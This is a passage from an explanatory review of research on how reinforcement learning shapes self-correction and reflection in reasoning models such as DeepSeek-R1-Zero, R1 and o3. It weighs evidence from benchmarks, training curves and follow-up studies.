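Training can also favor only choices the model sometimes makes. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that most tokens in a chain of thought are nearly certain given the text before them, while a minority are uncertain. The uncertain tokens include "wait" and "however", which often mark points where the reasoning can branch. At these points, some of the 16 outputs may include a check while others continue without one, so GRPO can compare them.

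*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tracks this process in eight models. Wang and colleagues collected phrases of three to five words that recur across many correct solutions, such as "let's try a different approach". They treated these phrases as signs of planning and everything else, including calculations, as execution. In many of the models, certainty about execution rose sharply early in training. The variety of planning phrases then grew, along with accuracy and the length of the traces. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model gains most at first from getting routine steps right, because one calculation error can make an answer wrong. They interpret "aha moments" as the point where the model discovers a new strategy and training reinforces it.

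These trends don't prove that planning phrases improved accuracy, because a longer trace has room for more kinds of phrases. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence. They report that a variant of GRPO that gives more weight to planning tokens outperformed strong baselines. But their planning phrases also include ordinary deductions such as "we can use the fact that", so the result isn't specific to self-correction.

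The formula can also affect trace length. *DeepSeekMath* averages the objective over the tokens of each output, so a wrong output of 10,000 tokens counts as much in total as one of 1,000 tokens, and each of its tokens is penalized a tenth as much. Traces could then grow longer for reasons unrelated to the value of checking. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most software libraries for this training now weight all tokens equally. Guo and colleagues write the objective in terms of whole outputs, so it is unclear whether this effect lengthened R1-Zero's traces.

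### What changed during R1-Zero's training

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and reached 86.7 percent with a majority vote over several outputs. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 percent, while accuracy on the easier levels soon plateaued.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages used to pretrain the base model contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. To address this concern, they also describe an experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, while the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9 percent. This suggests that the gains don't depend on having seen the traces of other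 reasoning models. The scores don't show whether the model learned to reflect, or how much its base version already did.

To measure reflection in R1-Zero, three experts drew up a list of words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". By the end of training, these words appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

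The word counts are only a rough measure of reflection. "But" and "however" are common in text that doesn't re-examine anything, and the counts in the supplement aren't adjusted for length. The traces grew longer throughout training, so some of the increase would have happened even if the model had reflected at the same rate per page.

An external change also helps explain the timing of the spike. Guo and colleagues write in the main text that thinking time grew through "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". But they report in the methods section that DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length at step 8,200, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and that accuracy and length jumped as a result. Before the change, a trace that reached the limit would have been cut off, presumably without a final answer and so without an accuracy reward. Long checks therefore risked losing the reward,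 and the higher limit reduced that risk.

The change in the limit can't explain everything, because the use of reflective words as a whole rose gradually and "wait" had begun to appear thousands of steps earlier. But the use of "wait" changed most sharply at about the same time as DeepSeek changed the limit, and no published experiment shows how much the new limit contributed. A second run with the old limit would show how much of the spike happens without the change.

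### The "aha moment"

The best-known evidence for R1-Zero's self-correction is a single trace from partway through training. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares the equation twice and obtains

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

The model later writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then writes that it will re-evaluate the problem step by step, returns to the original equation and begins squaring again. The printed passage stops there.

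The passage shows that the model could interrupt its own work and start again without a prompt telling it to, but not that it could correct a mistake. The algebra up to the equation above is right, and the new attempt begins by repeating it. The next, harder step is to factor the equation into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0 and discard the false solutions that squaring introduced, which leaves only x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The printed passage includes neither this step nor a final answer.

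Guo and colleagues also chose this example because they found it interesting, so we can't infer from it how often such moments occurred or how often they helped. They write that it was an aha moment for them as well. OpenAI researcher Hunter Lightman recalled in an interview with Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, that reading early outputs from OpenAI's models was "a kind of aha moment" for many people. These reactions help explain the excitement, but the word counts and test scores are stronger evidence of what the training did.

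### What DeepSeek taught R1 by example

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started again from the same base model and trained R1, the model it released for general use, in four stages.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 on thousands of "cold-start" examples. To make them, DeepSeek had R1-Zero generate several traces for each question and kept the readable ones that reached the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues say they preferred reasoning that "incorporates reflection and verification", told in the first person.

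The second stage was reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. In the third, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning traces from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned the base model on both sets. The last stage was more reinforcement learning. It used rules to reward answers to reasoning questions and, in the final 400 steps, added trained reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

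The table follows the model through these stages. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high-school students.

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1,444 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold-start examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1,534 |
| R1 Dev2 | First reinforcement stage | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1,687 |
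| R1 Dev3 | 800,000 supervised examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1,746 |
| R1 | Second reinforcement stage | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2,029 |

Part of R1's reflective style therefore came from examples that people had selected and edited. R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tends to use "we" or no first person. Guo and colleagues warn that this vivid style may lead users to trust the model too much. They attribute the style mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and caution against reading it as a sign of human-like intelligence. A "wait" or "hmm" in an R1 trace is therefore weaker evidence of spontaneous self-correction than the same word in an R1-Zero trace.

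Training on examples of reflection and verification did not by itself produce DeepSeek-R1's accuracy. After this cold-start stage, the model scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the difference. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small number of examples, so the comparison doesn't prove that imitation is inferior to reinforcement learning.

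With enough examples, a model can learn this way of reasoning well by imitating another model's traces, without being rewarded for its own answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model, on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, and it scored 72.6 percent on AIME. The same base model scored 47.0 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

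Guo and colleagues argue that backtracking explains why reasoning models do so much better than older ones. Taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent, far below the 79.8 percent R1 scored with a single answer. But GPT-4o and R1 differ in many ways besides backtracking. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but had different later training, is a closer comparison, and it scored 39.2 percent. Even that 40-point gap reflects everything R1 learned in its later training, including how to make better first attempts.

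R1 also doesn't always recover from a mistake. When it made 64 attempts at each AIME problem, at least one was right for 90 percent of the problems, about ten points more than its average for a single attempt. Guo and colleagues note that its traces sometimes get stuck in a wrong line of reasoning, and that starting over can then succeed where continuing does not.

### How o3 checks its programs

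*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) contains OpenAI's most detailed account of how o3 checks its own answers. The paper compares early versions of o3 with o1 and o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI trained further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for high-school students.

For o1-ioi, people designed the checking procedure. The system generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and ran them on test inputs the model also wrote. It grouped the programs whose outputs agreed, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The system scored 213 out of 600 points at the IOI. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the procedure added nearly 60 points.

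OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems without this procedure. The model generated 1,024 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | – |
| o1-ioi with the designed procedure | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3, early versions | 2,724 | 395.64 |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points. o3's rating on Codeforces put it in the 99.8th percentile of competitors.

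o3 had learned to do some of the checking inside its own trace. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that tried every possibility. Such a program is too slow to submit but simple enough to be more reliably correct. o3 then ran both programs on small inputs and compared the results. In the example that OpenAI printed, o3 tests its solution on random strings of up to four letters, using only the letters a and b. A mismatch would reveal an error in at least one of the programs. In this case there was none, so the example shows o3 checking its work but not correcting it.

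OpenAI writes that such strategies "emerged naturally from end-to-end RL". This fits the mechanism in GRPO, since solutions that pass such a test are more likely to be right and earn a reward. But OpenAI doesn't describe the training data, so we can't rule out that o3 saw examples of the technique. It also doesn't show how the behavior developed or compare o3 with a model trained without the reward. The IOI score also depended on OpenAI choosing 50 programs out of 1,024, so it doesn't measure how well o3 corrects itself in one trace.

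The feedback is external because it comes from running the two programs, even though o3 writes the slow program without being told to, chooses the inputs and works out what to do about a mismatch. The same is true when o3 runs its program on a problem's sample tests. OpenAI trained o1 to run code in this way too, so some of o1's corrections in programming may also have relied on external feedback.

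The test still depends on the model's understanding of the problem. If o3 misreads the question, both programs may contain the same misunderstanding and agree on the wrong output. Running code is good at catching a faulty algorithm but much less useful for catching a misread question.

R1 can't use tools, so when it writes that it will verify a result, it can do so only by reasoning further. R1 and R1-Zero are therefore better evidence than o3 of self-correction from internal feedback, even though o3 solved harder programming problems.

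## Whether training creates self-correction or strengthens what pretraining left

DeepSeek's researchers described reflection as emerging during R1-Zero's training. Other researchers think the base model could already reflect and that reinforcement learning only made it do so more often. If reinforcement learning creates the ability, developers should be able to add it to almost any model that sometimes gets a question right. If it only strengthens an existing habit, how much a model gains depends on what it learned in pretraining, and some models will gain little.

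GRPO seems to support the view that training strengthens what pretraining left, because it can only reward text the model has already generated. But many small changes in probability can make an extremely rare behavior common. So the two sides disagree partly about how rare a behavior must be before training to count as new.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

The most direct test is to look for reflection in R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, used the R1-Zero template to give 500 MATH problems to this model and to base models from the Qwen and Llama families. They searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and checked the counts against GPT-4o-mini's judgments. Nearly all the base models reflected at least sometimes. On a problem about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3 Base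 wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

Training made R1-Zero reflect more often than its base model on the same questions. To see whether this helped, Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. In nearly half of these comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate. The comparisons could hide a benefit, though, because a model may reflect more when its solution is already going badly.

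The training data for DeepSeek-V3 Base included some text from OpenAI's models, so it may have picked up reflection from them. Essential AI avoided most of this problem by studying OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on ordinary web data. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), its researchers tested 40 checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) on six sets of questions about mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. They put an error into a worked solution, added the word "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue.

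The checkpoints recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set. This standard is easy to meet because some sets contained thousands of questions. A more informative result is that accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76.

Essential AI also tested the checkpoints on their own errors, using only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly. The checkpoints corrected at least one error in 154 of the 240 combinations. Averaged over the six sets, compute had a correlation of only about 0.36 with accuracy, but about 0.72 with explicitly acknowledging an error. With more pretraining, the models became more likely to write that something was wrong, but this did not reliably lead to a right answer.

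Silver and colleagues ran a similar test on finished models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, Llama 3.1 405B inserted an error in them, and the original model continued as if it had written the error. The table gives the results on GSM8K. Only R1 and QwQ are reasoning models.

| Model | Accuracy without a planted error | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |
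| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |

The two large ordinary models still reached the right answer on more than 40 percent of the problems, so models can correct some errors within a trace without reasoning training. The smaller ordinary models rarely recovered, which suggests that training would have much less to strengthen in them. R1 did about twice as well as the best ordinary model, but it is also by far the largest of the seven, so we can't tell from the table how much of its lead comes from training. QwQ's score fell to 24.0 percent when a different model had written the opening, while R1's barely changed, so QwQ's self-correction apparently depended on continuing in its own style.

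Reflection could also become more common simply because the traces grow longer. GRPO may encourage this growth, because it penalizes long wrong answers less per token. Liu and colleagues removed this bias in a variant called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by an output's length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. When they trained a small Qwen model with ordinary GRPO, its responses kept getting longer after the reward's growth had slowed. With Dr. GRPO, responses grew less, and wrong answers became substantially shorter without a loss of accuracy.

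The bias is unlikely to fully explain R1-Zero's longer answers. It favors short right answers, but R1-Zero's right answers on the MATH problems averaged 4,965 characters, up from 621 for its base model. Wrong answers grew from 1,039 to 8,206 characters, so both became about eight times as long.

### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

If ordinary models can already correct errors, we need to explain why they so often don't. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error in either the user's message or the model's own response. In the printed example, a user asks for 1 + 1 and suggests that the answer is 3, and the model corrects the user. When the user only asks the question and the model's own response begins with the wrong answer, the model ends its response without correcting it.

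Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 60 percent of the time when the error is the user's and 21 percent of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models without reasoning training. The tests ranged from trivial questions to school mathematics and harder problems with errors from real model outputs. Because the error is the same in both versions, a model that corrects only the user's must know enough to correct its own.

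Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. The table compares three models with their reasoning counterparts, which ran without the added "Wait".

| Ordinary model | Accuracy | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |

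On this test, adding one word improved self-correction nearly as much as reasoning training did. Tsui could also trigger corrections by changing a model's hidden activations directly.

Tsui's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning data contains few examples of anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. In several common datasets, the median example had no markers such as "wait" or "hmm". In two large datasets of traces from reasoning models, the median example had 30 and 170 such markers, respectively. This fits Guo and colleagues' argument that solutions written by people often leave out reflection.

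To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, which reduced the blind spot by 76 percent. On the school mathematics problems, the blind spot fell from 97 to 35 percent, although over 98 percent of the traces covered other subjects. The model therefore seems to have learned to check its work across subjects. Like the Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's examples, it needed no reward for correct answers.

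There is much less evidence that models can correct the errors they make naturally. When Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own work and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. A planted error is often one the model would not have made, so the model probably has the knowledge to correct it. Every example in the main tests contains an error, so "Wait" can only help there. In normal use it would also follow right answers, and a model might change some of them to wrong ones.

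Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation of the blind spot. They describe a model's internal state after token t as a vector hₜ. A matrix of derivatives, Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁, measures how a small change in one state affects the next. Multiplying these matrices over a stretch of text gives a matrix F, which describes how an early error spreads. The spectral radius of F, ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If F acts repeatedly, errors die out when ρ is below 1 and can grow when it is above 1. The paper's first theorem states that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

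The theory makes four assumptions:

- The matrices Jₜ have a bounded size.
- Each state is the previous state plus a smooth update.
- F has a single leading eigenvalue.
- Each step of reinforcement learning changes the weights by a limited amount.

The second assumption does not fit a standard transformer, the type of network these models use. A transformer adds such updates from layer to layer as it processes a token, not from one token's state to the next token's.

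The theorem about "Wait" has a more serious problem. Under this theorem, a marker triggers correction exactly when its sensitivity κ, which measures from 0 to 1 how strongly it changes the state, is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). If ρ is 1.5, this threshold is −0.2, so every marker would trigger correction, even one that changes nothing. A model with this ρ would therefore always correct itself, which contradicts the first theorem's conclusion that such a model has a blind spot. The proof also derives that κ must be below the threshold, but then states that it must be above.

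Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions match measured blind spots with a typical error of 3.2 percent, but a good fit can't resolve this contradiction. The theory also gives no convincing reason why it matters who made the error. In Tsui's experiment, the model processes both errors as text in the same way, apart from the label marking whose turn it is. Tsui's explanation from training data is simpler, and the fine-tuning experiment supports it.

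### Whether base models catch up with enough attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot solve even with many attempts. This is a broader question than whether base models reflect.

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 2 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent, so its pass@1 is 1.5 percent. With 256 attempts, it has a 99 percent chance of solving the first and a 92 percent chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96 percent. Training then raises the first rate to 60 percent and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises to 30 percent because the model solves the first problem much more reliably, but pass@256 falls to 50 percent because it can no longer solve the second.

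Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models trained for mathematics, programming and questions about images. The table shows one of their runs, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

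Given many attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a Qwen base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it started from solved 19 of these.

A right answer after hundreds of attempts may be luck, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. For five of the six problems they could judge clearly, the base model had produced at least one valid solution.

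One of the solutions they print as correct is less convincing. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model gets a negative number, writes that there must be an error, and tries again. On its last attempt, it uses 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024 and 805 for one that should be 905, but the mistakes cancel when it subtracts, and it reaches the right answer, 73. The base model flagged an impossible result without being told to look for one, but it did not correct its work. Luck can't explain the whole pattern, however, because the results were similar in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing is nearly useless.

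Other studies suggest that part of the gain in pass@1 isn't an improvement in reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 percent on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 0.0 percent when the question was in the R1-Zero template. Training with that template can therefore produce a large gain mostly by restoring an ability that the template had suppressed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting, with a modest gain in reasoning after longer training. The study also examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model solved only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model could solve all of them when given 64 attempts at each.

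The strongest reply accepts that pass@256 falls but attributes the fall to training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its chance of at least one success in 256 is already almost exactly 100 percent. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's outputs less varied, so that it stops solving other problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that the model began solving some during training but stopped solving others. Pass@256 fell because the losses increasingly outweighed the gains. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

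This is good evidence that the total can fall even when there are real gains. It does not prove that the base model had no chance on the newly solved problems, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77 percent of the time.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how strengthening existing skills can, in practice, give a model a new ability. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the rate per step to 90 percent, it succeeds 12 percent of the time. Self-correction could help in the same way. If the model also catches and fixes half of its remaining errors, each step is 95 percent reliable and the whole solution succeeds 36 percent of the time. The model can then solve a problem that was out of reach for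 any realistic number of attempts, without having learned a new skill for any step.

Two other replies are weaker. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared rewarding correct answers with sharpening, which only makes a model's likely outputs likelier. Sharpening gave three small models limited gains, and rewarding correct answers helped much more. This shows that training needs information about which answers are right, but those answers may still have been among the base model's rarer outputs. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that most of the useful patterns in a model's activations were present from the start of training and grew stronger. Another 13 had a link to reasoning that was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clear by the end. These could be new or could have been too weak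 to detect earlier.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) tries to separate these possibilities. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes all eight attempts within the length limit and gets every one wrong, which excludes problems it failed only because it reached the limit. The study concludes that training mainly helps models finish and answer reliably, and rarely lets them solve new problems. The test can still count a problem as new when the base model could occasionally solve it, since a model with a 5 percent success rate fails eight times in a row 66 percent of the time.

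The evidence so far suggests that the training runs researchers have been able to examine mainly strengthened abilities left by pretraining, and expanded them slightly. Most of these runs were small. The run in the table above used about 460,000 outputs, compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. Pass@k also measures solved problems rather than reflection. A model could learn to check its work far more often and still solve only problems that its base model occasionally got right.

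### Which models can learn to reflect

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that rewarding correct answers works only if the base model sometimes produces them. But an experiment with two small models showed that occasional correct answers are not enough to make a model reflect.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and received the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen improved sharply after about 30 steps and reached about 60 percent, while Llama reached about 30 percent.

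The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviors in the models' outputs: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backward from the target. Qwen did all four more often than Llama before training began. As Qwen improved, it checked and backtracked more, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

This was only a correlation, so Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the missing behaviors, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions ended in wrong answers, so it had learned how to search rather than which answers were right. Llama stayed at 30 to 35 percent when the examples had an empty chain of thought, and also when they had placeholder text of the same length, so extra length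 alone did not help.

When the examples contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failed attempts and tried one combination after another until it found one that worked, so counting words such as "wait" would miss this kind of checking.

Training on examples written for one game might teach habits that work only in that game, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried general mathematical text. They selected web documents that contained the four behaviors, used a larger Qwen model to rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, Llama performed about as well as Qwen. A second Llama, trained on documents in the same format with few of the behaviors, improved little.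 The experiments cover only small models and one game, but they are the clearest evidence that a model that lacks the habit of reflection can acquire it with little extra training and then improve more from the same rewards.

A model's knowledge of mathematics also affects how much it gains from reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.2-3B's average on five mathematics tests from 3.3 to 6.8 percent. After further pretraining on mathematical web pages, the same training raised it from 6.0 to 14.8 percent. When they also added pretraining on questions joined to their answers, reinforcement learning raised it from 0.1 to 20.7 percent. The version with the lowest starting score gained the most, so accuracy before reinforcement learning is a poor guide to how much a model can improve.

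In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to correct itself entirely from pretraining. They trained models on artificial school-level mathematics problems whose solutions contained wrong steps, each followed immediately by a correction. The models became more accurate, and they rarely made mistakes even when the training solutions contained many.

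Ye and colleagues concluded that a model must see such examples during pretraining to truly learn to correct errors. This seems to conflict with Tsui's result, in which about 5,000 examples after pretraining removed most of the blind spot. The difference may come from the models' pretraining data. Llama was pretrained on a vast amount of human writing, which includes people changing their minds and fixing mistakes, so fine-tuning may only have had to make an existing pattern more likely. A model pretrained only on flawless artificial solutions would have no such pattern to strengthen.

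## How often reflection inside the trace corrects an error

Reflection can confirm good work as well as repair mistakes, so researchers have to track whether a model's answer changes during the trace to measure how often it corrects itself.

### Following the answer through a trace

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, did this by locating candidate answers, which are lines in the trace that answer the question or need only a trivial last step to do so. A separate language model listed these lines without judging them, and a program then compared each one with the known answer.

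The text between one candidate answer and the next counts as a reflection. It is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. It can also turn a right answer wrong or replace one wrong answer with another.

If the right answer is 27 and the candidate answers in a trace are 15, 15, 27, 27 and 27, only one of the four reflections is corrective, even though it made the final answer right. So a model that keeps restating its answer will have a low share of corrective reflections, however good it is at fixing errors.

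Kang and colleagues tested eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems and collected 3,427 traces from each model. Over 90 percent of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong one. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five sets. The last column is the gain divided by the share of first candidate answers that were wrong.

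| Model | First candidate right | Final answer right | Net share of errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |

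Reflection used between 16.8 and 47.8 percent of the tokens and added at most 3.5 points to accuracy. Kang and colleagues conclude that the first try largely determines the result. But the gains equal between 7 and 19 percent of the first-try errors. Reflection must have fixed at least that share, because the gains already subtract any right answers it made wrong.

These figures are uncertain. People checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted about 94 percent. The error rate of about 6 percent is larger than any of the gains, so some apparent corrections may be intermediate results wrongly extracted as answers.

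### Repeated checks of easy questions

Most of the models checked easy problems more often than hard ones. Traces from R1-0528, a later version of R1, contained an average of 6.3 candidate answers on MATH-500, the easiest set, and 3.7 on the 2024 AIME. Magistral averaged 9.3 on MATH-500 and 3.9 on the AIME. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged fewer on MATH-500 (2.5) than on the AIME (3.5). *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites a benchmark that tests for both too much and too little thinking, on which even o3 scored only 71.1 percent.

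Kang and colleagues see this as a sign that models don't match their reflection to a problem's difficulty. But each check of an easy answer is short. After its first candidate answer, R1-0528 wrote about 2,200 tokens on MATH-500 and 3,450 on AIME.

Checks also seem to help more on easy problems. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2 percent for the first candidate answer to 97.4 percent for the final answer, cutting its errors by two-thirds. On the 2024 AIME, it rose only from 81.7 to 82.1 percent. This makes sense if errors on easy problems are mostly slips, which a second look can catch, while errors on hard problems come from not knowing how to solve them.

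An experiment with early stopping provides a partial check on these numbers. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them, and ended the trace at the first one. On MATH-500, this halved the number of tokens but lowered accuracy from 97.4 to 94.4 percent. The error rate more than doubled, so the later reflections had been correcting some wrong answers.

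Across all five sets, stopping at the first candidate saved 29.9 percent of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. The researchers then added a second small model that predicted, from the question alone, whether reflection was likely to help. If it was, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate. This saved 24.5 percent of tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, which means almost a fifth more wrong answers. Other settings saved 12 percent of tokens with a loss of one point, and 40.7 percent with a loss of 8.1 points.

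### Whether models learn to correct from examples of reflection

Kang and colleagues investigated why models improve when they learn from traces full of reflections if most reflections change nothing. They took correct traces by R1 and Qwen3-8B that stated the right answer more than six times. They cut each trace after its first candidate answer, after its second, and so on up to its sixth, and each time had the model that wrote it produce the final answer. This gave six training sets with increasing amounts of reflection. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered only about half as many questions as the one with the least.

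The researchers fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on each set. With Qwen3-8B's traces, the models trained on the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the least. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 of these points and later reflections for 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. With R1's traces, the gain was 3.8 points, of which reflections accounted for 1.15.

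These training sets could not teach much about correction. Even the shortest version of each trace had to end in the right answer, so the first candidate was normally right and the later reflections had no error to fix. A second experiment therefore varied the share of traces that contained a real correction from 0 to 100 percent. Whatever the share, a wrong candidate was followed by a right one only about 4 to 6 percent of the time.

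Kang and colleagues found a similar result when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First candidate answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the gain from later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Rewarding correct answers therefore mainly improved the models' reasoning before their first candidate answer.

### Changes of approach in the middle of a trace

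d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for larger changes, like the one in R1-Zero's "aha moment". A trace counted as containing a shift only if it had an explicit cue such as "wait" and then a material change, such as a new method or the rejection of an earlier idea. GPT-4o judged the traces that contained a cue, and unclear cases counted as no shift.

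The researchers trained two Qwen models and a Llama model with GRPO and saved checkpoints during training. They tested the checkpoints on MATH-500, and gave the smallest model cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. Of the more than one million traces the models produced, 6.3 percent contained a shift.

In the smallest model, 2.6 percent of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 16.4 percent of traces without one. This comparison is misleading because more than four-fifths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4 and 32.7 percent, respectively. After adjustment for the problem and the temperature, traces with a shift were still about 8 percentage points less accurate. Shifts did not become helpful later in training either.

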